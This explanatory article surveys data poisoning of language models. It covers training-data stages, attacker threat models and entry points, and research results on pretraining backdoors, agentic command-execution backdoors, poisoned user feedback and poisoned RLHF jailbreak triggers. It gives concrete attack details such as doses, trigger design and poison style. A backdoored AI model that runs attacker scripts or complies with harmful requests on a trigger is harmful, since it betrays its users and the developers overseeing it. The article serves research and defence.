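# Data poisoning of deployed language models: attacker access to closed and open-weight models, and the part played by trust and price

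## What is data poisoning, and what makes a model closed or open-weight?

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a machine-learning system learns from so that the system later misbehaves in ways its users do not expect. For example, a coding assistant built on a poisoned large language model might write competent code for months. Then a programmer's request contains a certain phrase, such as the name of one company's internal software library, and the assistant leaves out the check that keeps strangers from reading the company's database. The code runs, and the programmer ships it. The assistant's earlier work showed no sign of the fault because only requests containing the phrase trigger it.

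That assistant is an illustration, though researchers have tried to build models like it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that earlier work found it harder to plant faults in generated code than to make a model produce gibberish on cue. Who could have tampered with the assistant above depends on who wrote the text it learned from, who could change the finished model, and whose computers it runs on.

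### How a model learns, and who supplies the data

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, used to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the preceding text. Training adjusts those numbers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual order of events in training, using OpenAI's InstructGPT as an example.

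Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer collects a huge quantity of raw internet text, most of it low quality, and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next token well. Anthropic points out that this text includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write something that might end up in a model's training data.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a model that merely continues text into one that answers questions. For this they need a small number of high-quality example answers written by people, who may work for the developer or for a company that sells such data. A customer may later fine-tune the same model on its own documents. Some developers also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation. The training data then comes from a model that somebody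 else may have trained.

Training on human feedback usually follows. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a reward model to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. A newer technique, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the ranked pairs, without a reward model. With either method, somebody who corrupts the rankings changes which answers the model is trained to favor. Paid raters supply most of the comparisons, and a developer may add ratings from ordinary users.

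An attacker's chance of success differs greatly between these stages. One blog post is a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus, while one example answer may be a noticeable share of a fine-tuning set. But even a tiny fraction can be enough to poison a model. In one pretraining experiment, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size tested, regardless of the amount of clean text.

### What counts as poisoning

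Researchers disagree about what "poisoning" means. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some use the term only for corrupted training data that a victim then trains on, while others include attacks in which the attacker trains the model and hands it over already corrupted. These two kinds of attack require very different access. In the narrow sense, data poisoning means placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker never handles the model directly, so the attack works only if the developer collects the data and its effect survives the rest of training.

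Weight poisoning means changing a finished model's parameters, by further training or direct editing, to add unwanted behaviour. The attacker needs access to the weights, and can then test the result and try again before anyone else sees it. Much of the literature calls this "model poisoning", but that term also covers tampering with the training procedure itself. In federated learning, where many computers train one model together, it means sending malicious updates.

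The coding assistant has a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. Early experiments used odd strings of letters such as "cf", placed somewhere in the text. Later ones, described in the review by Fendley and colleagues, use triggers that a search for a fixed string would miss, such as a political topic or a particular sentence structure. A date can also be a trigger. Attackers want a trigger that is rare in normal use, because otherwise ordinary users will set it off by accident and complain.

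Some poisoning doesn't involve a backdoor. An attacker may want a model to repeat a false medical claim to everyone who asks about a drug, without requiring a special phrase in the prompt. This kind of attack reaches more people than a backdoor but is easier to notice, since any tester who asks about the drug will see the false claim.

Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of triggered tests in which the model does what the attacker intended. Write $f$ for the model, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger to an input, and $\phi$ for a check that returns 1 if the output is what the attacker wanted and 0 if not. Over $n$ test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the rate is

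$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi\big(f(T(x_i))\big).$$

Suppose the assistant gets 200 requests containing the phrase and writes unsafe code for 180 of them. The attack success rate is 90%. If the model also writes unsafe code for 60 of the same 200 requests when the phrase is removed, the trigger accounts for only 60 of those 90 percentage points. The rate therefore means little unless we also measure how the model behaves when the trigger is absent. Fendley and colleagues call this clean performance, and a competent attacker keeps it close to that of an untouched model.

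Some experiments measure an attack's success by degree instead of counting successes and failures. When Anthropic and its partners trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger, they measured perplexity, roughly how improbable each token of the output is, on 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger. They counted a wide gap between the two as success. These results cannot be converted into a percentage, which is one reason figures from different papers are hard to compare. Another reason is that terms are used loosely. For example, "stealthy" can mean that a poisoned text is hard to spot, or only that the attacker needed little of it.

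Persistence and efficiency also matter for a model in real use. Persistence is how well the planted behaviour survives later training or attempts to remove it. An attack that succeeds 100% of the time when first tested in the laboratory can disappear after the developer's next round of fine-tuning. Efficiency is how much effect an attack has for a given amount of poisoned data.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

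Prompt injection, the attack most often confused with poisoning, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The attacker adds text to a finished model's input that steers the model away from what the application's designer intended. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and has no dependable way to tell them apart. The attacker may type the text directly or hide it in a web page or email that the model later reads on a user's behalf.

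Data poisoning also includes planting documents in a retrieval system. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. An attacker who can add documents to that store can change the model's answers without any training. According to *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, an experiment called PoisonedRAG reached a 90% success rate by planting five texts for each targeted question in a database of millions. Removing those texts ends the attack, whereas deleting poisoned training data does not repair a model that has already been trained on it.

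Whether the model's weights changed is a more reliable test for telling poisoning from injection than how long the effect lasts. Vectra AI distinguishes them roughly by duration, with injection lasting for a session and poisoning lasting permanently. But *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from another vendor, Invicti, notes that an injected instruction saved in an assistant's long-term memory or in a shared document store affects every later session that reads it. Whether the weights changed also determines who has to do the repair.

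Data poisoning is different from ordinary malware in a model file. Weights are numbers, but some file formats for storing them, such as Python's "pickle", can also carry program code that runs when a user loads the file. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer reported that a repository at the top of the trending list on Hugging Face, a site that hosts one of the largest collections of downloadable models, had a loading script that installed password-stealing software. Such an attack infects the user's computer even if the model itself behaves normally. A virus scanner would not detect a poisoned model whose file contains no malicious code.

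Industry categories do not follow these distinctions. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a ranked list of the main security risks in applications built on language models. Its entry *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covers tampering with pretraining data, fine-tuning data and "embedding" data, the numerical form in which many retrieval systems store text. Some of what OWASP calls poisoning therefore does not change the model's weights. In the August 2026 edition, the entry dropped one place to LLM05:2026 and expanded to include the subversion of fine-tuning. Its definition mentions an "unsafe process" as well as an adversary, so it also covers accidents.

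The fifth-place ranking mainly reflects practitioners' worry. For the 2026 list, OWASP combined a vote among practitioners with data on 7,714 recorded incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Invicti reports that the vote carried three-quarters of the weight. Supply-chain risks, which include misplaced trust in downloaded files, are a separate entry in fourth place, and weaknesses in retrieval stores have another. A tampered download could plausibly fall under more than one entry.

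### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer and its hosting partners. Everyone else sends text to a service and gets text back, often through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. Some developers still let customers fine-tune a closed model through the service, which gives the customer a modified copy but no access to its weights.

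*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. The same company can release both open-weight and closed models. OpenAI, best known for closed models, has also released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. People who download a model can make altered copies, called derivatives, by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model, compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, or attaching an adapter, which is a small add-on set of weights. Many publish their derivatives, and others build on those. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models therefore tend to have longer supply chains than closed ones, often across several jurisdictions, and that one participant in a long chain can more easily insert a backdoor.

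Most open-weight models are released without their training data. Anyone who downloads one can run it, probe it and examine its internals, but cannot inspect the data it learned from. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so outsiders can search the data for suspicious documents. They can also study which sources the developer used, which could help an attacker planning for the next version. Public weights alone do not give a cautious user what they want from any of these models, which is provenance, a verifiable record of where the model and its data came from and who changed them.

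An open-weight model is not necessarily self-hosted. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a company that runs them. Like customers of a closed model, they send text to somebody else's computer and trust the company to run the model it advertises. The host could serve an altered copy, or it could leave the weights alone and add hidden instructions to each request, which would not be poisoning but might look the same to the user. People who run the weights on their own machines don't have to trust a host, but they have to check the download themselves.

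### Describing an attacker

Security researchers use a threat model to describe what an attacker wants and can do. For poisoning, the parts that matter are access, knowledge, goal and reach.

Access is what the attacker can change. Vassilev and colleagues classify it by capability, which separates the attacks above fairly clearly. Data poisoning requires control of some training data, and weight poisoning requires control of the model's parameters. Typing a prompt injection requires only the ability to query the model, while hiding one in a web page requires control of a resource that the model reads.

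Knowledge refers to what the attacker knows about the target and its training. Fendley and colleagues point out that many papers on data poisoning assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure and can test attacks against it beforehand. An outsider usually lacks that knowledge of a closed model, so the success rates in these papers are better read as showing what a well-informed attacker could do than as a forecast.

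An attacker may want to make the model useless (by having it produce gibberish on cue), make it wrong in a chosen way (by having it write unsafe code), make it leak private information, or switch off its refusals so that someone can misuse it. These goals differ in difficulty, and a result for gibberish does not apply to the other goals.

Reach is the number of users or systems that one successful poisoning exposes. The NIST taxonomy does not classify attacks by reach, which is hard to measure. Download counts are a poor proxy because a single download may serve thousands of customers or never be used. Wider reach also tends to require access that is harder to get. An attacker may need little more than a bad dataset to poison a copy that one firm fine-tuned for itself, but this exposes only that firm. Altering a popular model at its source exposes everyone downstream.

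The table lists the places where an attacker could get in.

| Entry point | What the attacker would change | Models exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Public web | Pages that a developer may later collect for pretraining | Closed and open-weight |
| Data supplier | Example answers, rankings or text sold to the developer | Closed and open-weight |
| User feedback | Ratings or conversations that the developer reuses in training | Closed and open-weight, if the developer trains on them |
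| Fine-tuning service | The dataset behind a customised copy | Any model offered with such a service |
| Developer's staff | Training data, training code or the weights | Closed and open-weight |
| Model repository | Published weights, or a derivative of them | Open-weight |
| Hosting company | The copy of the weights that it serves | Open-weight, and closed models at a partner's site |

An intruder who uses an employee's stolen password belongs in the same row of the table as that employee. OWASP's *Development-time threats* notes that the engineers who prepare data and train models typically work in an environment separate from regular software development, which gives attackers another place to break in. The public web is the only entry point in the table that requires no password, contract or customer account.

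## Can an outsider poison a model by writing on the public web?

An attacker who writes on the public web needs no contact with the developer, who often takes training text from someone else's copy of the web. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly publishes copies of a large part of the web. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), Common Crawl accounts for 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, three public collections of training text. A single comment under an article can therefore end up in the training data of several unrelated developers.

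This route is the same for closed and open-weight models, because publishing the weights doesn't change what the model learned from. Fully open models are a partial exception, because an attacker can test a document against their published data filters before posting it.

Researchers have mostly studied three questions separately: how poisoned text gets into a training set, how much of it an attacker needs, and whether its effect lasts. This is partly because planting poison on the live web could harm real users.

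### Getting text into a training set

Hundreds of early papers on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) described two ways an outsider could do this.

One attack exploits expired web domains. The publishers of large image datasets such as LAION-400M usually release a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of those addresses are on domains that have expired, and whoever buys such a domain controls what later users download from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in such datasets. When COYO-700M came out in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for under $1,000. The researchers bought a few domains from each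 dataset, returned only "not found" errors, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

These prices don't apply to language models. Their training text comes mostly from stored copies of web pages, and buying a domain later does not change those copies.

The other attack does apply to text. Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, though about a third of reversions took longer than an hour. A snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when the software reached it, and the software works through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues estimated from the timing data that well-timed edits could get malicious text into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For the other languages they studied, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They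 made no edits themselves, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and its bans on offending addresses to keep a real attacker below these figures.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the 6.5% of Wikipedia an attacker could poison would be up to 0.27% of a training set, because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data used for OLMo, a fully open model. Graf and colleagues count Wikipedia as only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, which would lower the poisoned share to about 0.004%. The two figures use different units and different versions of the dataset, so neither is wrong. An attacker aiming at a closed model would not know which is closer to the share in that model's training data.

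The maintainers of six image datasets responded to the 2023 paper by publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file changes at all. Checking downloads against these hashes stops the expired-domain attack but also discards good data. Of 2.9 million images still online from a dataset collected in 2018, only 1.1 million matched the originals, because websites resize and re-encode their pictures. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed holding each snapshot for a day before release. They estimated that editors catch about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day.

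Graf and colleagues looked at something more ordinary, the comment section. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a randomly chosen page would end up in a finished training set:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page accepts comments}) \times P(\text{comment is extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes the filters}),$$

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of those pages they replaced real comments with planted ones, then ran the text-extraction tool used for Dolma 3, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Dolma 3's filters kept 5.5% of the resulting pages. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%.

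The attacker gets one poisoned page into the training set for roughly every 750 pages tried, or every 25 pages that have comments. This estimate probably overstates the attacker's success, because nobody posted anything on a live site, where a spam filter or moderator could have removed it. The same method ruled out advertisements, because the text that advertisers place on other people's pages doesn't appear in the plain text that developers extract.

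### How many documents does it take?

Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They then put every model through clean fine-tuning and direct preference optimization and checked which of four planted behaviours remained.

Three of the poisoned behaviours appeared in the finished models. The first was a backdoor whose trigger made some models produce nonsense for up to 100% of prompts. The second was a backdoor that made the model repeat its whole input, which could include a company's private instructions. In models above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a hand-written extraction prompt did against clean models. The third behaviour had no trigger. The poisoned text praised one product over another or stated a false fact, and the models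 became more likely to give the attacker's answer to any user.

The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, failed because the models never learned the behaviour, not because later safety training removed it. When given the trigger, they often produced broken text instead of a coherent harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour needs more poisoned examples than the others. They tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish attack, which still survived at 0.001%.

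If an attacker always needs to control 0.1% of the training data, models get harder to poison as training sets grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters rather than the percentage. The figure of 250 documents comes from this experiment.

They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called "Chinchilla-optimal" after the model whose developers proposed it as the best use of a fixed computing budget. The largest model saw 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that ratio, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random,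 using three random seeds for each setting, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50, the point where the text becomes visibly worse. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. It succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, and it also succeeded with 500. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this made no visible difference.

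The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so for the largest model

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same training set would have to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of that length. This is roughly 620 times as many. More generally, $n$ documents of $\ell$ tokens each in a training set of $D$ tokens give a poisoning rate of

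$$r = \frac{n\ell}{D}.$$

If the attack needs a fixed rate $r$, then $n$ must grow in proportion to $D$. The attacker's work stays the same as $D$ grows if the attack instead needs a fixed count $n$, because the required rate shrinks.

| Training set | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
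| 10 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | 0.0000042% | about 6 million |

The last row extrapolates far beyond the models that Souly and colleagues trained. They suggest that the count stays flat because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean text. The two effects may not keep cancelling out at larger sizes. The team found the same dependence on count when it poisoned fine-tuning data.

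Graf and colleagues combine the figure of 250 with their own estimate and conclude that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages. At their measured rate, the number is about 190,000, of which only some 6,300 would have comments. Automated commenting software could easily handle that many, but treating these comments as equivalent to the documents Souly and colleagues used is too generous to the attacker. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain about 9,400 words, while the documents contained 420,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that 250 snippets of that length would poison a model.

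Souly and colleagues also found that a backdoor can fade. They tested this on a different model, the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, whose developers published its intermediate states so that others could resume training from them. Here the trigger made the model switch from English to German. The attack success rate was close to 100% immediately after poisoning, then fell slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean training. How quickly it fell depended on how the poison had been spread through the earlier training, but the team had only three cases to compare, so they declined to name a pattern.

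In an appendix, they report that their pretraining attacks did not persist through post-training, the fine-tuning and other stages that follow pretraining. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did persist, but the two results may be compatible because the attacks differed. Even at their 0.001% rate, Zhang and colleagues used about a million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as in 250 documents, and wrote them as conversations between a user and an assistant, which is closer to how people use the finished model.

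### From gibberish to running commands

Gibberish is easy to teach because almost any nonsense will do. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the 250-document result does not by itself prove that an attacker could plant a complex behaviour, such as a policy for stealing data, in a frontier model. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a behaviour more useful to an attacker in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026).

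The researchers trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb. They then turned each one into an agent that takes a request and issues commands on the user's computer. All of the later training used no poisoned data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks that a program can check. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The model memorizes one fixed command, but the attacker can rewrite the script at any time to change what it does on the user's machine.

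Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on a particular company's machines, so the attacker would have nothing more to do after training.

The table gives the results after all the clean training, with poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

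| Model size | File path: at least one success in 32 tries | File path: per try | Rare string: at least one success in 32 tries | Rare string: per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92% is the share of prompts for which the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attacker trying to break into one company, but the per-try figure of about 51% is better for comparison with other papers.

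The backdoor was also well hidden. The poisoned agents never issued the command on a standard set of terminal requests without the trigger, and issued it in at most 0.06% of tries on trigger-free versions of the attack prompts. Unpoisoned models never issued it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter model scored 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one scored 58.3%, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor.

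Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate was 30.2% before fine-tuning, when the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests.

The style of the poison mattered a great deal. Documents written as ordinary technical prose, which stated the link between trigger and command as fact, reached 92.7%. Documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger reached 3.2%. Zhang and colleagues had written their poison as conversations, so their results may understate what a better-designed attack could do.

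The backdoor was much weaker at lower poisoning rates. Hu and colleagues reduced the rate for the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger, using one training run per rate. On the 32-try measure, the backdoor scored 20.0% at a rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% (50,000 documents), and 1.4% at 0.0005% (2,500 documents). The team attributes the slight rise at the lowest rate to chance. At that rate, the backdoor still succeeded on 0.07% of individual tries, or about once in 1,400, against 0% without the trigger. The 1.4% should be compared with the 20.0% for the same trigger, not with the 92.7% for the other one.

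With 250 documents, which had been enough to produce gibberish, the attack had a 0.0% success rate in all five runs. Three runs used the file-path trigger, one at each model size, and two used the rare string on the two smaller models.

### Why a rate does not establish a count

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same 100 billion tokens, so a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 100 million poisoned tokens for each model. The result is equally consistent with an attacker needing 0.1% of the data and with an attacker needing 100 million tokens regardless of the training set's size. Distinguishing between these requires keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the training set grows, as Souly and colleagues did for an attack that makes a model output gibberish.

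Some of the smaller runs in the appendix come close to such a test. With 50,000 documents and the rare-string trigger, success after all training was 0.6% for the smallest model on 15 billion tokens, 20.8% for the middle one on 40 billion, and 0.8% for the largest on 100 billion. Under a constant-count rule, these rates should be similar, and they are not. But each comes from a single run, and results in this setting vary widely between runs. In the main experiment, three runs of the middle model with this trigger ranged from 0.3% to 9.4% when only the random seed changed. The appendix results therefore neither support a constant count for commands nor rule one out.

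The only dose known to work well is 0.1%, or about 500,000 short documents, judging by the document counts at the lower rates. To deliver that many through comments, at the survival rate Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would have to post more than 12 million, each several times longer than the ones they tested. The threshold may be much lower. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues report no runs between 250 documents, which had no effect, and the full dose.

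### Would it work on a frontier model?

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, because success rose steadily with model size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for a different behaviour. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the preference rose by about 20 percentage points at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept 7.4 points of that increase and the largest only 2.6, even though the largest had seen far more poison in total. The results may differ because clean fine-tuning changes how a model answers everyday questions but leaves a backdoor intact, since the examples almost never contain its trigger. Neither team tested this explanation. The largest model in either study is far smaller than commercial models, so extending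 either trend to a frontier model is a guess.

Filtering makes the attacker's task harder than the laboratory counts suggest. Souly, Zhang, Hu and their colleagues all placed their poison directly in the training set, so their figures count only documents that have already passed whatever filters a developer uses. In the pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested, the filters rejected about 94% of the pages carrying planted comments. Most of those pages would have been rejected without the poison too, since pages with their original comments survived only slightly more often (7.2% against 5.5%).

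The gibberish backdoor has the best evidence that an attack needs few poisoned documents, but it is also the easiest to catch. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a filter for improbable text may detect it. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted claims about products. Poison in ordinary English is more likely to get through, but experiments so far suggest an attacker needs much more of it.

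Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, made no difference in the same study. The tool compared whole documents, so it missed the same comment repeated under different articles. A tool that compares passages might do better, but it would still have trouble detecting poison like that of Hu and colleagues, who varied the subject and style of every document.

The outsider also doesn't know what else is in the training data. Graf and colleagues tested a single public pipeline, and a commercial developer may run its own crawler, filter more strictly or give less weight to anonymous text. Many developers now end pretraining with a phase called midtraining, which concentrates on selected high-quality data. Hu and colleagues say nobody knows how well poison survives it. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training set, the attacker at least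 doesn't need to know how large the set is.

Post-training at a large developer is probably much longer than in any of these experiments. Hu and colleagues used about 144,000 fine-tuning examples, 9,369 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. Their strongest backdoor showed no sign of weakening over those stages, which is worrying, but the slow fading that Souly and colleagues saw in Pythia would have been easy to miss in such a short run. I don't think either result settles what much longer post-training would do to a backdoor.

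Finally, the attacker cannot test the attack on the target model beforehand. In the main experiment by Hu and colleagues, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger differed only in random seed, yet scored from 24.4% to 83.5%. A research team can average over such runs, while a real attacker gets one, cannot inspect it before release, and cannot correct a badly written document once a developer has stored it. A well-funded attacker could practise on a substitute, since pretraining the 4-billion-parameter model took four and a half days on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips, and then hope that the result transfers. The attack did work without knowledge of the victim's architecture or conversation format. Failure also does the attacker little harm, because text that stays online can enter the next crawl and the next model's training data without further work.

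## What other ways into a closed model are there?

The other ways into a closed model require at least a user account, and some require a contract or a staff password. They bring the attacker closer to the later stages of training, where datasets are smaller and less training on clean data follows.

### Votes from ordinary users

Chat services often show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and a developer may train the next version of the model on those votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could plant a false belief in a model this way. As evidence that developers train on user feedback, the paper cites OpenAI's 2025 account of an update that made GPT-4o too flattering.

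A voter controls the prompt and the vote but doesn't write the model's answer. Hillel and colleagues therefore used prompts that made the model pick at random between a true statement and a false one, then voted for the false one. The randomness matters because training has nothing to reinforce if the model already gives the false answer every time. GPT-5 produced the false statement in 43% of 150 attempts, so the prompting step works on a strong commercial model. The researchers could not train GPT-5, so they tested the effect of training on the votes on smaller open-weight models, mainly the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr.

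Their main training method, KTO, learns from single votes instead of ranked pairs. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a vote $f$ of $+1$ or $-1$, it minimizes the average of

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta f\,(d - z)\big), \qquad d = \log p_{\text{new}} - \log p_{\text{old}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability before this training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $z$ measures how far the model has drifted overall. An upvote raises the probability of the answer and a downvote lowers it, whether or not the answer is true.

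The standard dataset had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned and the rest ordinary feedback. The table gives the share of answers that contained the planted content.

| Planted behaviour | Choosing between two options | Answering an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that an invented animal exists | 5% before, 65% after | No effect |
| False stock-market news | 34% before, 80.7% after | No effect |
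| Code that skips a security check | 53% after | 60% after |

The two-option results overstate the effect an ordinary user would see. After training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned, the model still answered open questions about the animal or the stock market as it had before. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. The attack on code worked better, perhaps because the model could already write the unsafe version and training only had to make it more likely to do so. But random choice between two options would score 50%, so the 53% means little without the untouched model's score.

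Ordinary votes did little to dilute the attack. In the two-option news test, with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the rate was still 73%, up from 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that votes on unrelated subjects don't counteract the planted claim. The training method mattered more. With direct preference optimization, the figure for the invented animal was only 11% on the two-option test and 5% on open questions. The researchers call this effect comparable to KTO's, but it looks much weaker.

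The attack also depends on how a developer handles votes. Hillel and colleagues simulated an attacker's voting record in a dataset instead of voting through a live service. They assumed the developer trains on the votes together with the prompts that produced them. A developer could discard prompts that dictate the answer, or limit how much any one account contributes, but the experiments included neither defence. If the attack succeeded, it would affect everyone who uses the next version, because the developer trains one model on everybody's votes.

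### Hired raters and data suppliers

A paid rater has more influence than a casual voter because the developer expects to train on the rater's work. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a rater who writes harmful prompts containing a secret word and then marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The goal is a backdoor that makes the finished model comply with any harmful request containing the word.

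The attack first has to corrupt the reward model. If $r(p, x)$ is the score for answer $x$ to prompt $p$, and $t$ is the trigger, the attacker wants

$$r(p, x_{\text{safe}}) > r(p, x_{\text{harmful}}) \quad \text{but} \quad r(p + t, x_{\text{safe}}) < r(p + t, x_{\text{harmful}}).$$

The reward model was easy to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr altered a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons and trained reward models on it. A reward model trained on the original data preferred the safer answer about 75% of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, lowered that to 44% when the trigger was present. Poisoning 4% lowered it to about 30%, while accuracy without the trigger barely changed.

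An attacker had to poison about 5% of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons, to get the backdoor into finished language models of up to 13 billion parameters. In the second stage, the reward model scores the answers, so the rater can no longer mislabel them. The 5% figure assumes that the developer reuses the raters' prompts in that stage, so that the trigger appears many times in training. Less poison was enough when training ran for longer or the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. If all raters did equal amounts of work, 5% would be the work of one rater in twenty, which is plausible in a small team but would take an organized group in a large workforce.

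Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, the stage that made this attack difficult. *SAFER* (2025), a study of safety in reward models, cites an experiment by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained with this method. It also cites work that manipulated models by flipping only 0.3% of the preference labels. The experiments differ in other ways besides the training method, so the tenfold gap between the 0.5% figure and Rando and Tramèr's is only a rough guide.

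Later work has looked at triggers that are harder to search for. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes results from PoisonBench, a set of tests for poisoned preference data, in which models also responded to variations of the trigger absent from their training data. *GREAT* (2025) aims for this effect by using triggers based on emotion instead of one fixed phrase.

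A rater may not get to write prompts. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who can only flip labels in a fixed dataset, which makes the effect on the model harder to predict. The paper also notes that honest raters disagree and make mistakes. A developer who finds a wrong label therefore has little reason to suspect an attack. As a simple precaution, Rando and Tramèr mention having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers.

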